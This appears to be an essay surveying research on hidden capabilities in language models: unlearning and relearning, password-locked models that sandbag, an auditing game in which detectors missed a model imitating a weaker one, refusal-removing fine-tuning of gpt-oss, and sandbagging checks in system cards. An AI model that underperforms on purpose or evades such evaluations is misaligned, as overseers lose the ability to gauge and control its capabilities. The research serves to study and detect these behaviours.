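A student can learn any unwanted skill its teacher still shows. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for the entropy-method teacher. It had also lost more of its ability to add and subtract, and its student gained less resistance to relearning.

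Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training a new model. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them, then repairs the damage by distilling from the undamaged copy. Each weight changes as follows:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

The constant α sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.30 give a new weight of 0.20 + 0.018 = 0.218. When α and β are both 1, none of the old weight remains.

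Relearning became slower as α rose. For Korean, resistance to relearning increased roughly in proportion to the extra computation, but for arithmetic the gain was worthwhile only when α was at least 0.55. The head start in relearning shrinks as more of the old weights disappear, which supports the claim that those weights store the capability.

At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining took, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels. It did less well when applied to a ready-made model, Gemma-2-2B, and tested on the WMDP questions. Relearning still slowed, but general knowledge scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the results were weaker because they distilled on too little text, about 0.015% of the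 amount used in the original pretraining.

### Knowledge in weights that can be deleted

Developers can also decide during pretraining where the model will store a subject, so that they can delete it afterwards. For each training example, the algorithm computes a gradient, which specifies how much and in which direction to change each weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) proposes multiplying parts of the gradient by zero, so that chosen examples change only a chosen part of the network.

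Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this method and tested it on a model with 254 million weights that learned from English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. The training treats three kinds of article differently:

- An article labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
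- For some of the other articles, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- The remaining articles train the whole network normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The method seems to tolerate labelling mistakes, which are unavoidable. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once training on labelled examples has concentrated Spanish in particular weights, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those same weights.

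They also measured how long each model took to reach the unfiltered model's loss on biology articles. The models trained on equal parts biology and other text, with about 260,000 tokens of biology per step. The savings below are relative to the strictly filtered model, which serves as the model learning the material for the first time.

| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to reach the unfiltered model's loss | Savings |
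|---|---|---|
| RMU, after pretraining | 50 | 0.86 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 0.07 |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment | 350 | 0 |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 350 | 0 |

The unlearned model needed a seventh of the training that the strictly filtered model did, but deleting the reserved weights left the model with no measurable head start. The deletion method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance, so at equal computation its general performance was slightly worse. Because this could itself slow relearning, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at an equal level of general knowledge. The two kinds of model learned at similar rates in the later stages.

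The deletion result also bears on the Harry Potter objection to Roger's test, that a little retraining might fill the gap left by a precise cut. The researchers cut a subject out of a trained network, and the network relearned it no faster than a model that had never learned it. But the rest of this network had been trained to work without the missing part, so the result might differ for a cut made in an ordinary model. The models are also tiny by current standards, and loss on biology articles is only an indirect measure of the ability to answer questions about biology.

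### How much related knowledge helps

A filtered model can read English and may know plenty of chemistry, so it should learn biology much faster than a network with random weights. This distorts the savings only if the comparison model has different related knowledge from the unlearned one. The unlearned Wikipedia model and the model whose training data lacked only the biology articles both knew about medicine and chemistry, yet the unlearned model took 50 steps and the filtered one took 325. That comparison gives savings of 0.85, which related knowledge can't account for.

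Comparing the two filtered models gives a rough estimate of how much related knowledge speeds up learning biology. The model also trained on medicine, chemistry and the environment learned biology in 325 steps instead of 350, a reduction of 7%. Some of this reduction may come from biology left in the training data rather than from related knowledge, since an article on an infection probably contains some biology.

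In other cases, prior learning helps far more. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, can cut the information it needs for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. If we calculate savings from information instead of steps, that is 0.90 to 0.99, as high as for many capabilities we would call stored. One could say that the model already had multiplication and only needed to recognise it in a new form, or that it had a closely related skill and learned the rest. I don't think any savings figure can show which description is right. It can measure how much of the learning was already done, which is often what someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know.

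### Measuring information instead of steps

The number of training steps is a crude measure of training because it depends on the learning rate and batch size. One alternative is to limit how much information training can add to the model, which Donoway and co-authors did in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) by training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

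At 32 bits each, a hundred weights can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. A model can't learn a broad subject from that, so most of the skill must have been there already. The argument weakens as the number of weights grows, since ten thousand could hold 40 kilobytes. Answer format may also explain part of the gap. The paper calls its method only a "potential route" to telling elicitation from teaching.

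*Bits That Count* (2026) makes this comparison using excess description length. It finds that when a model already has a capability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of its best performance, and that teaching a model a comparable capability it lacks takes orders of magnitude more bits. In controlled experiments, the difference depended on what the model knew beforehand.

Donoway and colleagues also look at how the excess per example changes as the training set grows. In the earlier hypothetical, one model's loss falls from 3 bits to 1 after 5 answers, and the other's does so after 500. With 100 training answers, the first model's excess is 10 bits, or 0.1 per answer, and the second's is zero because it hasn't improved yet. With 1,000 answers, the excess per answer is 0.01 bits for the first model and 1 bit for the second. Donoway and colleagues treat the first model's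 falling excess per answer as the sign of eliciting and the second's rising excess as the sign of teaching. When they shuffled the labels so that there was nothing general to learn, the excess fell to almost zero, as it should.

An evaluator could look for these signs without training a comparison model from scratch. But the quick learner's excess per answer would also have risen at first, between its first answer and its sixth, so whether a case looks like eliciting depends partly on where the measurements begin. Answer format can also mislead, because a model that is being taught a skill may learn the format first. Its excess per answer then falls for a while before the slower learning of the skill pushes it up. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

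## Judging a model whose hidden capability is unknown

Most of the comparisons above rely on something an outside evaluator rarely has, such as a password, an unlocked copy, or a matched model that never learned the subject. Usually the evaluator has one model with a low score and must decide whether it could do better. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic published an auditing game that tested how well people can make that judgement. They built Cedar and Oak, the locked models described earlier, for this game.

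### The rules of the game

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tasks. A blue team of similar size received the models and their scores, and estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging on each task. To win, the blue team had to give both locked models an overall probability of at least 90% and every honest model at most 50%. A referee also had to rate the evidence behind each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

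| Model | Built from | What the red team did to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Locked it on many kinds of task |
| Oak | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Locked it on cybersecurity exercises only, and gave it Baobab's habits |
| Baobab | Devstral-Small | Trained it to overuse double negatives and repeat multiple-choice options |
| Maple | Mistral-Large | Trained it to slip into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning |
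| Yew | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Added 300 layers that do nothing |

The odd habits prevented the blue team from winning just by spotting which models had extra training. Yew had 73 billion parameters but performed like the eight-billion-parameter model inside it.

The five tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, cybersecurity exercises in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which it knew to be honest. It was not allowed to compare the five models with one another or try to work out which originals they came from, because a real evaluator might have only one unfamiliar model.

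The team first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could also fine-tune them on up to sixteen correct demonstrations. The team received no feedback on its performance between the two phases.

### Without training

The blue team classified only Oak correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and at just 25% for Cedar, and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its verdict on Oak was also partly wrong. It thought Oak was more likely to be sandbagging on the reasoning puzzles (92%), where it wasn't locked, than on the cybersecurity exercises (75%), where it was.

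Five models are too few to measure how accurate the team's methods were, so the reasons for its mistakes are more informative than the score. Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time, and calling them all honest would get three right. The rules also rewarded extreme probabilities, so the team probably exaggerated its confidence.

Some of the misjudgments came from reading the models' answers. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's work found impossible arithmetic, such as 33.9 − 105.7 = 33.9, and took it as a sign of deliberate failure. It also found Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew aroused suspicion by repeating commands that had already failed, which seemed strange for a model of its apparent size. The team found no such signs in Cedar, whose mistakes imitated those of a real weaker model.

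Reading the models' answers had worked better in a 40-hour trial game. One locked model had been trained on answers from a model told to make subtle mistakes, and it made errors such as rounding to one decimal place when the problem asked for two. The team judging the models gave a 91% probability that this one was locked. The team also did not accuse any of the three models that the red team had left unmodified.

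Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The team tried sixteen additions to the system prompt, including psalms and a fake administrator override, and found that honest models often improved as much as locked ones. Cedar improved less than Yew. Maple's success rate at tic-tac-toe rose from 5% to 48% when the prompt included a successful game. The team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but the opponent always plays the same way, so a model can succeed by copying the moves. Because the prompt supplied the answer, it was not a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' terms.

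Linear probes trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones gave consistently high readings on Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives that the red team had trained into Baobab and Oak. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to change its mind.

### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team took a question that the model under test usually got wrong and fine-tuned the model on one successful answer by a Claude model. The team saved copies after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 passes and kept whichever did best on the task, which probably inflated the gains a little. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after this training, including runs the researchers made after the game. Dashes mark pairs for which they report no result.

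| Task | Cedar | Oak | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 75 → 92 | 80 → 87 | 92 → 92 | 91 → 91 | 63 → 69 | 61 → 71 |
| Programming | 44 → 53 | 53 → 59 | 53 → 55 | 57 → 57 | 40 → 40 | 39 → 47 |
| Science questions | 37 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 55 → 65 | 49 → 54 | 26 → 35 | 30 → 36 |
| Cybersecurity | 31 → 59 | 28 → 64 | – | – | 18 → 25 | 21 → 25 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59 → 100 | – | 28 → 98 | 5 → 59 | – | 97 → 100 |

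After training on a single demonstration, both locked models scored higher on every task where they were locked than they had with the password. As a result, the blue team raised its probability for Cedar to 96%. It lowered its probabilities for Maple and Oak to 49%, just inside the limit for an honest model. This made its verdict on Oak wrong, which had been its only correct one, and it ended with two right out of five. It hadn't had time to train any model on the cybersecurity exercises, where Oak's gain would have been obvious.

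Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team continued to believe, mistakenly, that it was sandbagging. Llama-3.1-8B, which the team knew to be honest, gained 10 points on the reasoning puzzles and 8 in programming, where Cedar gained 9. The huge gains at tic-tac-toe have the same explanation as Maple's earlier gains. A single demonstration can teach the task, because one successful game contains everything a model needs to repeat it.

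Leaving out tic-tac-toe, no honest model gained more than 10 points, while Cedar gained as much as 28 and Oak 36. A rule that flagged any model that gained more than 15 points would have caught both without a false alarm. But a threshold is easy to choose after seeing the results, and a model hiding only 10 points, the minimum the rules allowed, could easily be mistaken for an honest one.

Removing a lock therefore proved easier than detecting one. An evaluator who only wants to know how capable a model is can use its score after training, whatever caused the lower score before. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations of the tasks in their dangerous-capability evaluations. They still want better detection, since a model that hides abilities on purpose is itself a problem.

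They also note that the method may not suit every model or task. Copying another model's answers can disrupt how a reasoning model works through problems, and there may be nobody who can write a perfect answer for an open-ended research task. A model with its own aims might also perform well during training, so that training changes it little, but then keep underperforming elsewhere.

### Broad and selective locks

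The blue team hoped that training on one task would reveal a lock on another. It did for Cedar, which gained 17 points on the cybersecurity exercises and 41 at tic-tac-toe after training on one science answer. Training Oak on a reasoning puzzle raised its score on those puzzles by 7 points but did not improve its cybersecurity score.

This seems to conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that training on a few demonstrations in one domain unlocked others, even when each had its own password. The results probably differ because their models were also locked in the domain used for training, so a model had to stop imitating the weak policy to reproduce a correct answer there. Oak already answered reasoning puzzles at full ability, so it could learn from a correct solution without any change to its lock. An evaluator may therefore need a demonstration of a task that the lock covers,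 without knowing which tasks it covers.

If training a model on one task also improves it on another, that doesn't prove the model was password-locked. Training Llama-3.1-8B on a single programming demonstration raised its score on reasoning puzzles by about 10 points, as much as training on the puzzles themselves.

The blue team also tried training the models on about 4,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests. Refusals almost disappeared, but neither locked model did better on the tasks, and most scores fell. Earlier studies had unlocked models this way, often with training examples much closer to the test tasks. When the team mixed in ordinary conversations to limit the drop in scores, Llama-3.1-8B improved by 9 points, so the team abandoned the idea.

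### Where Oak's extra points came from

Oak's accuracy on the cybersecurity exercises was 28% without its password and 41% with it, a gap of 13 points. One demonstration raised Oak's accuracy by about 35 points. That gives a recovery fraction of about 2.7, although 1 is supposed to mean full recovery. Either the demonstration taught Oak a great deal or the password didn't bring out everything Oak could do.

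Taylor and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model they made Oak from, before and after the same kind of training. Its scores can be used to divide Oak's gain into parts.

| Step | Accuracy | Points | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak without and with the password | 28% → 41% | 13 | The lock |
| From there to the original model | 41% → 57% | 16 | Something the password doesn't undo |
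| Original model after one demonstration | 57% → 63% | 6 | The ordinary benefit of this training |
| From there to Oak after one demonstration | 63% → 64% | 1 | Chance |

This compares only scores, and two models with the same score may have solved different exercises. Still, it suggests that the original model already had most of the excess performance. The training that created the lock seems to have harmed Oak's use of tools even when the password was present. At tic-tac-toe, which also requires tools, Oak scored 37% without the password and 39% with it, while the original scored 100%.

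The harm may have been superficial. Oak often failed because it labelled a tool "function" instead of "name", so the software couldn't run its command. The red team thought the gap between locked and unlocked performance might disappear if the software accepted either label. A successful demonstration shows the right label, so it could correct this mistake without teaching Oak anything about cybersecurity.

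One demonstration did little for weaker models that lacked the skill. Llama-3.1-8B, which Oak had learned to imitate, gained 4 points on the same exercises, and Yew gained 7. Both are much less capable than Oak in general, so neither is a matched comparison. But one solved exercise can't contain the methods needed for dozens of others, which range from breaking ciphers to examining files. Most of Oak's excess was therefore probably elicited, and much of what the demonstration taught may have been how to format a command. Running the locked model again with software that is more forgiving about command format would test this.

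If we use the trained original's 63% as the ceiling instead of Oak's score with the password, the recovery fraction falls to about 1.03. A model can do at least as well as it scores with the password, and it may be able to do better.

### Fine-tuning to estimate the worst case

Developers also fine-tune models to find out how capable they could become. This matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights, because afterwards anyone can train away its refusals or add to its skills. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

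They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its general ability. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and answer questions from several specialist datasets. Some of these datasets contained laboratory protocols with mistakes that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted for gpt-oss to find.

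The released model scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above human experts on those questions, but it remained below experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level for biology, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the trained model did not reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

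Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. They didn't need to separate elicitation from teaching any further, because an attacker benefits from either. Their method is therefore useful for deciding whether to publish weights, but it can't show whether the model had a hidden capability. Comparing the model trained only for compliance against the one also trained on biology wouldn't settle this either, since compliance training failed to unlock Cedar and Oak.

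The researchers briefly tried supervised fine-tuning for cybersecurity and found that it helped little. This is weak evidence against a simple lock, because a few good demonstrations would usually have broken one.

The resulting estimate is the highest capability the researchers reached, and it could be too low because someone else might do better. They also compared gpt-oss with other open models that they hadn't fine-tuned, which, as they acknowledge, underestimates what those models could do. The finding that gpt-oss added little to existing risks may therefore be better supported than it appears from the scores.

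### Sandbagging checks in system cards

Anthropic (2026) released a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic used another model to look for sandbagging or refusals in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, according to the card as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some of the transcripts came from partly trained versions of the model.

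Anthropic used a similar check for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Sandbagging*, an online summary, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each of 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Of these, 403 came from the final model on tasks outside biology. The other 597 covered biology and came from a version that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.

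Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests removes one common reason for a low score. Partly trained versions are also useful, because a skill that appeared halfway through training but not at the end would need explaining. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' game had neither kind of version. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that even changes to the prompt became informative once they could compare a locked model with the original.

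But the main step, in which a model reads transcripts and looks for signs of sandbagging, resembles the method that failed on Cedar. In validation, the blue team's scanners caught 84% of the transcripts from models it had told to sandbag, but they found nothing suspicious in Cedar. Success on prompted sandbagging is therefore weak evidence about whether a grader would notice a model that imitates a weaker one.

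The more reliably a check detects hidden capabilities, the more reassuring a clean result is. Suppose a check detects 80% of models with hidden capabilities and never flags a model without them. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model has a hidden capability fall to a fifth of what they were. If the check detects only 5% of such models, the odds fall by only 5%.

Mowshowitz objects that the Opus 4.6 check relies on a model's visible reasoning to show that it is holding back. He describes Anthropic as believing that this reasoning might not mention sandbagging every time, but that a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. He doubts that this will stay true, and expects it to fail when the danger is greatest. Cedar and Oak partly illustrate the worry, because they underperform without reasoning about it. But the red team trained that behaviour into them directly,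 and a model that had to decide for itself when to hide a skill might leave more evidence.

More recent reports give further reason for caution. The news outlet Transformer reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it put less of its reasoning into words. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that its own tests were therefore of limited use. OpenAI says in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports no new concerning alignment properties.

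### Poor elicitation or deliberate hiding

Most of the causes of low scores in this section are forms of under-elicitation that involve no hiding. A model may use the wrong label for a tool, respond badly to a prompt, refuse, or lose some ability during later training. Fine-tuning can correct all of these, just as it can correct a lock. Even adding noise to the weights improved Taylor and colleagues' models roughly in proportion to how far they had fallen below the original model, whether or not the password was present. An improvement therefore shows that a model had been underperforming, but it doesn't show why.

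Psychologists who test people for feigned memory loss look for a more specific sign, a score far below chance, which also revealed some of the locks described earlier. A person guessing on 100 four-option questions has about one chance in 7,000 of getting ten or fewer right. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding correct answers.

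A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that Llama-3-8B spread its choices almost evenly when answering honestly but chose option E or F 58% of the time when told to sandbag. If the correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always chooses E scores at chance whatever its ability, so a test for below-chance scores would miss it. A preference for one letter could also come from confusion rather than sandbagging.

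A more direct test for deliberate hiding would keep the questions, format and tools the same and change only what the model is told about the consequences of a high score. Ordinary under-elicitation gives little reason for accuracy to change between these versions. If accuracy fell when the prompt said that a high score would block the model's release, that would be much harder to explain without deliberate hiding. Tice and colleagues used this kind of prompt to get Mistral Large to underperform. However, a model that recognises every version as a test might behave the same way in all of them.

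There is little public evidence that models deliberately hide capabilities outside tests designed to make them do so. In the best-known cases, researchers told a model to underperform, trained it to do so, or wrote a scenario that gave it a reason to. Taylor and colleagues think current models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, though they say they can't offer strong assurances. They also suggest that developers might cause hidden underperformance by accident. Shallow unlearning could hide a dangerous skill without removing it, and training against refusals might stop a model from saying "I can't help" but leave it giving poor answers. In either case, the capability would be hidden even though no one, including the model, had tried to deceive the evaluator.

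## How far the comparison with animal and human learning holds

Some of psychology's best-known findings about learning closely match the model results, including the return of responses that training had suppressed and the quick relearning of forgotten material. The maze experiment is one of the poorer matches.

### Responses that return after extinction

A rat that hears a tone before each of several mild shocks soon freezes at the tone alone. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without a shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call extinction. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of such learning, extinction gradually erases the link between tone and shock. *The computational nature of memory modification* reports wide agreement that this is wrong, because the response can return without any new pairing of tone and shock.

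| What brings the response back | Psychologists' name for it | Nearest result with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Returning the animal to the place where it learned the response | Renewal | The password, or the opening text that restored much of an RMU model's biology score |
| A shock without the tone | Reinstatement | Fine-tuning an unlearned model on ten passages of general biology |
| The passage of time | Spontaneous recovery | None |

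The psychologist Mark Bouton attributes these effects to a second memory. During extinction, the animal learns that the tone is harmless, and this new memory competes with the old one. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* adds that the tone now has two meanings and that the surroundings help determine which one prevails. This explanation is close to the hypothesis that unlearning adds an inhibitor and leaves the knowledge in place.

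Reinstatement is weaker evidence for the old memory than it seems, because the extra shocks might make the animal afraid of the room, even though they can't reteach the link with the tone. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, shocks bring back more fear if the animal gets them where it is tested. Fine-tuning on general biology text raises a similar doubt about models, which is why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were a useful control.

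In renewal, fear also tends to return in a place the animal has never seen, because what it learned about the tone being safe is tied to the room where it learned it, while the fear carries over to other places. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models show the reverse pattern. They answer badly by default and well only with the password, because their training included many wrong passwords. An evaluator who reasoned from extinction would expect some unfamiliar prompt to bring out the skill, but with these models that probably wouldn't happen. Le and colleagues' evaluation-triggered lock is more like extinction, since the model answers badly only when the prompt shows signs of an evaluation.

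Spontaneous recovery has no counterpart because a model's weights don't change while they sit on a disk.

Different mechanisms may also underlie the different ways a response returns. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, a study of ageing mice, cites work in which damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, abolished renewal but not reinstatement. Damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, abolished reinstatement but not renewal. So even in animals, an explanation that works for one kind of recovery may not apply to another.

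A response can also return when its replacement is no longer rewarded. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes an experiment by Diaz and colleagues in which rats learned to press the middle of seven levers, then to pull a chain instead. When neither action was rewarded, the rats briefly pressed the levers more often and spread their presses across the seven much as they had at first. They could not have learned this pattern from rewards in the last phase, because there were none. A Qwen model's habit of writing Python also returned under training with random rewards, which similarly suggests that the habit already existed, although that training changed the model's weights.

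### Relearning a forgotten list

In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later timed himself relearning them. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* describes his measure, savings, as the share of the original learning time that relearning saves. Someone who can't recite any of a list may still relearn it faster than they first learned it, so the measure can detect memories that a recall test misses. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, had one person spend 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after intervals of 20 minutes to 31 days. The results resembled Ebbinghaus's from 1880.

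Savings figures for models use the same fraction as Ebbinghaus's but a different baseline. He compared relearning with the same person's first attempt. A language model usually learns biology during pretraining, mixed in with everything else, so there is no separate first attempt to time, and the comparison has to use a second model instead.

Nonsense syllables were a good choice for testing memory because a person can't work out the next one from general knowledge. Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays have the same advantage, though they were easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining.

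### When performance misleads

*Learning versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews evidence that performance during training is often an unreliable sign of lasting change. People can learn without visibly improving, or improve during training without learning much that lasts. Bjork (1999) points out that some training methods produce quick progress but poor retention or poor transfer to other tasks, while others slow progress but lead to better retention or transfer.

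A locked model that fails a test has learned something that its performance doesn't show. Unlearning is the opposite case, where performance changes during training but the change doesn't last. Soderstrom and Bjork report that learners often judge what they will retain by how well they perform during practice. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a score that fell to chance during unlearning will stay there.

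The comparison is loose, though, because psychologists usually test retention by waiting, and waiting doesn't change a model. Further training is a harsher test, closer to checking whether a student still knows French after a term of studying Spanish.

### Blurred memories in early networks

Decades before language models, researchers had seen artificial networks recover forgotten material without being retrained on it. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described the effect in 1986, and Hinton and Plaut analysed it in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). Hinton and Plaut taught a small network 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary strings, then five new pairings, which spoiled its recall of the original ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairings, its recall of the other 50 improved almost as much early in retraining. This held even when they retrained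 it on only ten.

Because the pairings were random, the retrained ones contained no information about the rest. Deeb and Roger's split-facts test relies on the same reasoning. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that the network spreads each pairing over many weights, so retraining on some pairings pushes all those weights back toward their old values, which helps the others too.

They calculated that, in a simple network with one layer of weights, a small training step on one pairing helps another pairing on average 0.25 times as much as a step on that other pairing would. If a pairing gets one unit of help from its own step, retraining on 50 pairings gives each untrained pairing 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units. Each retrained pairing gets 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units, so the untrained pairings gain 0.94 times as much as the retrained ones. With ten retrained pairings, the ratio would be 2.5 / 3.25,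 or 0.77. These figures apply only at the start, because the benefit to the untrained pairings shrinks as retraining continues.

Hinton and Plaut hadn't found a well-controlled study of the effect in people, but they predicted that it should be detectable. *Free-Lunch Learning*, a later mathematical analysis, reports that people who relearn some words of a forgotten language seem to recover others. It also proves that networks that spread their associations over many weights must show the effect, and that the effect becomes more likely as the number of weights grows.

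### Why unrelated training can help

Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found something stranger. After a network has partly forgotten a task, training it on a new and unrelated task often improves the old one. Their explanation is geometric:

1. Treat each weight as a coordinate. Every possible setting of the network is then a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights.
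2. Let A be the point where the network does the old task perfectly, and assume that it does worse the farther it is from A.
3. Forgetting moves the network to a point B, at distance r from A. Draw a sphere of radius r around A. Everywhere inside this sphere, the network does the old task better than it does at B.
4. Training on an unrelated task moves the network in a straight line from B toward another point, C, at distance d from A. If the line passes through the sphere, the network gets better at the old task before it gets worse.

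The line misses the inside of the sphere only if B lies on the cap that faces C. If forgetting is equally likely to move the network in any direction, the chance of this is the cap's share of the surface. In n dimensions, that is

q = ∫₀^θ sin^(n−2)(φ) dφ / ∫₀^π sin^(n−2)(φ) dφ, where cos θ = r/d

If C is twice as far from A as B is, the formula gives these values:

| Dimensions | Chance that the old task doesn't improve |
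|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | less than one in a million |

In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly at right angles. B is then off to the side of the line from A to C, and the path from B to C at first leads slightly closer to A. In the example, the network gets at most about 11% closer to A than it was at B, so this argument gives reason to expect that some improvement is very likely, but not necessarily a large one.

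Harvey and Stone tested this on a network like Hinton and Plaut's. They trained it on 100 pairings, disrupted these by training it on five others, and then trained it on another five. After one pass over the last five, the network had improved on the original pairings in 63.4% of 380 runs. By the sixth pass, fewer than half of the runs still showed an improvement. When they disrupted the network with random noise instead, 65.3% of runs improved after one pass, and more than half remained better throughout the 50 passes.

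These rates are well below the near certainty that the geometry predicts. Harvey and Stone attribute the gap to their assumptions, since real training doesn't follow a straight line and forgetting caused by training doesn't move the weights in a random direction. They also mention Hinton's suggestion that the new training may just make the network's outputs less extreme, which would reduce its average error even if it retained nothing useful from the old task. A small improvement after unrelated training therefore isn't proof of storage without a control network that never learned the task.

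The geometric effect might help explain why a few bad answers slightly unlock some password-locked models. It seems too weak to explain the much larger recoveries after unlearning, where the training probably undid something specific.

### A motive or a signal

Password-locked models learn to perform poorly, unlike the rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze experiment. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and poor answers otherwise. The hungry rats had no such training and explored the maze without finding food, so they had no reason to hurry to the goal box.

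The rats changed their behavior because they had a new incentive. Fine-tuning on a demonstration changes the model's weights and also shows it how to do one instance of the task. The meal must have changed something in the rats' brains too, but it didn't show them which way to turn. The maze experiment is closer to the test for deliberate hiding described earlier, which leaves the weights alone and changes only what the model is told about the consequences of a high score.

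A password is more like what psychologists call a discriminative stimulus, a signal for which response will be rewarded, than an incentive. A pigeon that gets grain for pecking only under a green light learns to peck when the light is green, but the light doesn't make it hungrier. The password resembles an incentive in that it brings out good performance without changing the weights, but it adds no reward for good answers.

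*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes another classic maze experiment, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place. They could use the same knowledge of the maze to find either food or water. A password, by contrast, brings out only the behaviour that training has linked to it, as the locks with a separate password for each subject show.

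### Information that a model can recite but not use

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether networks, like these rats, can learn something irrelevant to the current task and use it later for another. They trained small language models from scratch on thousands of artificial codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols to output symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's pairs, some encoded a message with it, and some did both. For some codebooks, a few pairs appeared in the lists but never in an encoded message.

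For example, a model might read many times that codebook 17 turns K into 7, but never see anyone use codebook 17 to encode a K. The trained models could recite such pairs, and could use them when the prompt included the list. But when they had to encode a message made up of these symbols without the list, their accuracy was close to zero.

The same thing happened with reversed facts. A model that had learned "Plato taught Aristotle" could answer "Who did Plato teach?", but it could answer "Who taught Aristotle?" only when the sentence was in the prompt. In a simulated maze, agents learned to find 15 of 20 objects and often passed the other five. When those five became the goals, the agents were much worse at finding them.

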